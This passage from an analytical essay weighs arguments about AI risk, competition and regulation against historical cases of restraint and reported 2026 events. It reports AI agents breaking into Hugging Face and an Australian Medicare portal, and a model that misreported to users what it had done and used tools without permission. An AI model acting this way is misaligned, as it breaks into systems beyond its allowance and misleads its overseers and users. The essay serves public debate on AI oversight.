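History partly supports both sides. Merchants who could write and calculate presumably did better than those who could not, so competition did push people to adopt new tools. But people who used calculators stayed in charge because a calculator cannot decide what a business should sell. The precedent is reassuring only as long as AI needs people to make such decisions.

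Mitchell thought AI would need humans for a long time. In her interview she criticised reports that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to block automated programs. A person had guided the model with prompts, suggested hiring someone and typed everything in, and GPT-4 had no access to the web. She added that calling one's AI powerful enough to destroy humanity was "great marketing". This is a fair warning about Tegmark's evidence, which included AI executives' statements about the dangers of their own products.

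Mitchell's correction about GPT-4 was sound, but AI systems have since become much more autonomous. In the McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents at large organisations, up from 27% a year earlier, reported scaling up AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps of a task by themselves.

The agents have also become more capable. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI agent completes a real, paid freelance project at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

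This rise makes it less certain that AI will remain a minor helper at work. It does not show that AI could run a company, because a freelancer gets a defined job from a client who has already decided what is worth doing. Fable 5.2 also fell short on more than half of the projects, so Mitchell's literal claim to Griffiths, that AI would not soon replace every aspect of human work, still stands.

Such a rise in AI's success rate could change what companies do. Suppose a human professional charges $100 for a project, checking an AI's attempt costs $10, using the AI costs almost nothing, and a professional redoes every failure. At a success rate of 2.5%, using AI costs $107.50 on average, more than hiring the professional from the start. At 41.3% it costs $68.70, and a company that refuses AI is at a disadvantage. At 95% it would cost $15, including $10 for checking.

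In her opening statement, Mitchell said it would make no sense to give unchecked autonomy and resources to an AI that lacked basic aspects of intelligence. But in the example, human checking becomes the largest remaining cost once the AI is usually right, so a company under pressure from competitors is most tempted to stop checking at that point.

### Resilience to shocks

Finally, Mitchell told Griffiths that complex systems such as society can be fragile but are also resilient, with institutions and technologies forming layers that protect people against a sudden shock. On stage she applied this to terrorists, arguing that even with AI's help they would need a series of highly improbable events to destroy humanity.

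Displacement, however, involves no sudden shock, and it would happen inside the same institutions that Mitchell expected to protect people.

Her argument does apply to early release. If a developer releases an unsafe system and it causes an accident, other institutions may contain the damage, but how well they do so depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose there are five layers of protection and each stops 90% of the accidents that reach it. If the layers are independent, only 1 accident in 100,000 gets past all five. But suppose all five rely on the same AI model, and in 1% of accidents a flaw in that model disables them together. Then at least 1 in 100 gets through, about a thousand times as many. Competition makes such shared failures more likely if it leads most organisations to buy the same few leading models.

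## What restraint and competition have looked like in practice

Both sides of the debate cited technologies that people had already given up or brought under control. LeCun's examples were nuclear-powered cars and a nuclear spacecraft, and Tegmark's were biological weapons, human cloning and medicines. In most of these cases, either people lost little by stopping or a law or treaty also restrained their rivals.

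### Technologies that people gave up

Ford exhibited a scale model of a nuclear car, the Nucleon, in 1958, but nobody ever built a working one. A reactor needs so much shielding that a real car would have been impractically heavy, so a company that dropped the idea lost nothing to its competitors.

Project Orion was a more serious plan. From 1958, American engineers designed a spacecraft that would drop nuclear bombs behind it and ride on the blasts. LeCun told Griffiths, in The Hub's interview, that people stopped such projects because it was "just too dangerous to have nuclear energy going around everywhere". The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in 1963, also played a part. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so Orion could not fly without a change to the treaty. The project ended in 1965. In *Death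 of a Project* (1965), Freeman Dyson, a physicist who had worked on Orion, blamed the Defense Department, the heads of NASA, the promoters of the test ban and the scientific community as a whole. The treaty also bound the Soviet Union, so the United States could drop Orion with less fear of a Soviet version.

Nuclear propulsion survived where it brought a military advantage. A nuclear submarine can stay underwater for months, and both superpowers built large fleets. In 1961 a reactor accident on the Soviet submarine K-19 killed eight sailors within weeks, but the Soviet navy kept building nuclear submarines. LeCun's examples therefore show that people will give up a dangerous technology when it offers them little, which Tegmark never denied.

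Tegmark told Griffiths that biologists had handled their risks best, because they "decided to get together and ban biological weapons in the '70s". Biologists did campaign for a ban, but governments made the decision. President Nixon ended the American weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, partly because his advisers saw little military use for it and the United States had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed in 1972, then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty provided for no routine inspections, so its other members had no reliable way to detect this. Tegmark's example shows that a country can hold back alone, but also that a rival may cheat on a ban without routine inspections.

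Human cloning is a better case for voluntary restraint. Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and nobody has since shown that they cloned a person. Many countries prohibit human cloning, but the United States has no federal ban. Tegmark thought there was a lot of money in it, which is doubtful because Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and few parents would accept such odds. A clinic that refused to clone people would not be driven out of business by one that offered cloning.

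Medicines are different because they make companies rich, so governments had to step in. Tegmark said that policymakers created the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after drug scandals in the 1950s. The agency is older, but scandals did give it its powers. In 1938, after a liquid antibiotic had killed about 100 people, Congress required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. Congress tightened the rules in 1962 because of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. Companies sold thalidomide in dozens of countries, but the FDA counted only 17 American cases because its reviewer Frances Kelsey, who did not profit from drug sales, had refused to approve it.

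### The pause that did not happen

The open letter of March 2023 asked companies to pause valuable AI work without a law or treaty to restrain their rivals. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the leading developers did not pause. Six months later, Tegmark told The Guardian that a "race to the bottom" had kept them from doing so. He had not expected the letter to stop anyone, but he considered it a success because it had made AI risk a respectable subject and helped to bring about US Senate hearings and a British summit on AI safety. By then he wanted governments to agree on safety standards first, which he thought would lead to a pause.

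The letter's failure does little to settle the disagreement between Tegmark and LeCun, because LeCun thought the models of 2023 were too weak to need a pause. The conduct of people who did believe in the danger is more informative. Musk signed the letter in March and announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. He may have thought he would build safer AI than anyone else, but he went ahead without waiting for other developers to stop.

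### What OpenAI held back in 2026

OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 is the best evidence so far against Tegmark's prediction. In July its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early signs that its next model, Astra, might have reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI had set no date for resuming its largest training run of that kind.

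In September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a new model for safety reasons. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was also less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

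So a company in the middle of a race can hold back a stronger model on its own, which Tegmark's "no company can pause alone" seems to rule out. But holding back was easier for OpenAI because it was in the lead and had less to lose by waiting. Its earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it in November, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, November 2026). OpenAI also did not wait long, and released GPT-6.2 Astra that month. Customers would notice both of GPT-6.1's flaws, so LeCun's argument that dangerous products have no buyers could explain the decision even if conscience played no part.

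Demand explains the pause in training less well, because customers do not see training. Political pressure may have contributed. TechSpot noted that OpenAI announced its slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. The pause also seems to have hurt OpenAI more than the cancelled release did. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

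OpenAI's leaders now describe the problem much as Tegmark did. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that in September Altman called on the industry to put egos and competition aside. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Altman had promised to match a commitment on evaluators by Anthropic, and that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted the US government to waive antitrust law so that companies could coordinate. Without a waiver, rivals who agree to slow down may be forming an illegal cartel. In November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to prove its safeguards before continuing. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of their post, they argued that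 a lab holding back on its own can lose ground.

In 2023 Tegmark could only report what executives had told him in private about competitive pressure. They now say it publicly, and one of their companies has lost something by holding back. Both facts make the executives more believable, but a leading company also benefits from rules that slow everyone down.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, also gave up some capability. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot kept about five-sixths of the possible gain. It then published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can try to train the missing skills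 back in. According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index by December. Moonshot did hold back, but the sacrifice was small and tells us little about what the company would do if safety threatened its position.

### Exceptions for what rivals do

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further development or release. In 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted nine frameworks that defined capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before deployment, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI's leaders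 can reject the advice of its internal safety group, and they are also responsible for keeping up with competitors.

On paper this is close to what LeCun said developers would do. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each reserved the right to do less if their rivals do less:

- **October 2024:** Anthropic wrote in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because its own addition to the risk would then be small.
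- **February 2025:** Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.
- **April 2025:** OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly.
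- **February 2026:** Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell short. It reasoned that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the world could become less safe.

These clauses are the clearest written support for Tegmark's argument, because the companies themselves name competition as a reason to lower their standards. One argument for the clauses is that once a careless rival has released a dangerous system, a careful company that holds back removes only part of the danger and may lose the influence it would need to improve matters. But every company can reason this way. If all three follow the least careful developer in the market, that developer sets the standard for them.

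Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to OpenAI's clause as soon as it appeared. A written exception does not show that a company has used it, and in September 2026 OpenAI made a stronger promise. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that the company would "slow or stop" systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, and he made no exception for rivals. He also asked for shared standards on when to slow down, which would make the exception unnecessary if every developer followed them.

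### An agent nobody thought too dangerous to run

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

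LeCun's promise that developers will not build what they cannot make safe would not have prevented this. It covers only systems developers recognise as dangerous, and OpenAI was running this agent because it thought the risk acceptable. OpenAI's rules were also out of date. eWeek reported that in August the company called its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

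The damage was small and OpenAI tightened its monitoring over the following months. This supports LeCun, who expects engineers to learn in roughly this way. The breach also doesn't show that competition caused the mistake, since a company with no competitors could have misjudged the same agent. Showing that would take evidence that OpenAI had shortened a test or skipped a safeguard to keep up with a rival.

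### Approval before sale

Mitchell and Tegmark both looked to governments to regulate AI. Lehane's post contains a mild example of the corporate resistance Mitchell had mentioned. He endorsed four California bills but admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them.

At a World Economic Forum event in January 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Town Hall* (2026), Tegmark was still calling for proof of safety before sale. He said that a drug company must run a clinical trial before it sells a pill that might make teenagers suicidal, but that an American company may sell an "AI girlfriend" to 12-year-olds without a trial.

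Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Developers still do not need the Commission's permission to release a model. In the earlier example, a penalty of 3.4 made both labs wait when the prize was 10. If the prize is a year's turnover, the maximum fine is only 0.3 on the same scale. Losing access to the European market would hurt developers much more.

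In October 2025 Tegmark's institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, opposed the ban in a debate with Tegmark the following month. Shapira transcribed the debate in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

Ball made almost the same claim as LeCun. If a model seemed likely to overthrow the US government, he said, "I don't think OpenAI would release that model", and neither would its competitors. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide would not have released it either if they had known what it would do. He wrongly said that the drug had harmed over 100,000 American babies, but his comparison is a good one, because companies can have evidence of a problem without drawing the conclusion that would cost them money.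 Thalidomide's manufacturer had received reports of nerve damage before anyone connected the drug with birth defects, and it went on selling it.

Ball mainly objected that no law could define superintelligence without also banning useful systems, such as one that solves hard mathematics and writes excellent code. Tegmark answered that a law would not need to define it. Regulators would list unacceptable harms, and a company would have to show with numbers that its system was unlikely to cause them, much as the builder of a nuclear reactor must show that a meltdown can be expected less than once in 10,000 years.

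That standard would be too loose for extinction. If companies released ten models a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving a century would be 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. The standard would also be hard to apply to AI, because it depends on calculating risk from how parts fail, as engineers can do for a reactor. Ball noted that aviation regulators mostly certify parts and procedures, and he doubted that anyone could list the equivalents for a system that can do almost anything.

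Ball also expected an AI regulator to expand beyond its purpose. He thought officials and unions would use it to block a helpful model that threatened jobs, and existing businesses would use it against new competitors. He wouldn't worry much about the result if the Supreme Court voted only on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, though he would not support such a law. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with a single requirement, a quantitative case that a system would not overthrow the government. The two were close on that narrow question but disagreed about the danger. Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that killed large numbers of people at around 0.01%, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if nothing like the FDA existed for AI.

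Ball thought the United States would lose a great deal by slowing down while other countries did not. Tegmark replied that China's leaders would never let a company build something that might overthrow them. He cited Musk's story of warning senior Chinese officials about this in 2023 and seeing China's first AI regulations follow within a month. The story is second-hand, and China had published draft rules on generative AI that April, before Musk's visit at the end of May. Tegmark may be right about what Chinese leaders want, but they would also have to believe the danger was real.

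Ball's most practical objection was that researchers have to build at least part of a dangerous system to find out whether it is safe. Under a ban, only an approved group could do this, and he feared the power it would gain. Requiring approval before sale avoids that monopoly, since any company may build and test systems. But it leaves testing unregulated, and the Hugging Face attack came from a model under evaluation. Unlike a new pill in a laboratory, an AI agent with internet access can do damage before anyone has decided whether to sell it.

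Tegmark made a better comparison in the same debate, to biologists who work with dangerous viruses. They need special laboratories and sometimes advance permission, whether or not they plan to sell anything. Ball preferred controls where AI meets the physical world, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. One of the California bills that OpenAI endorsed would require this screening. It could stop someone from ordering the ingredients of a weapon that an AI had designed, but it would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face.
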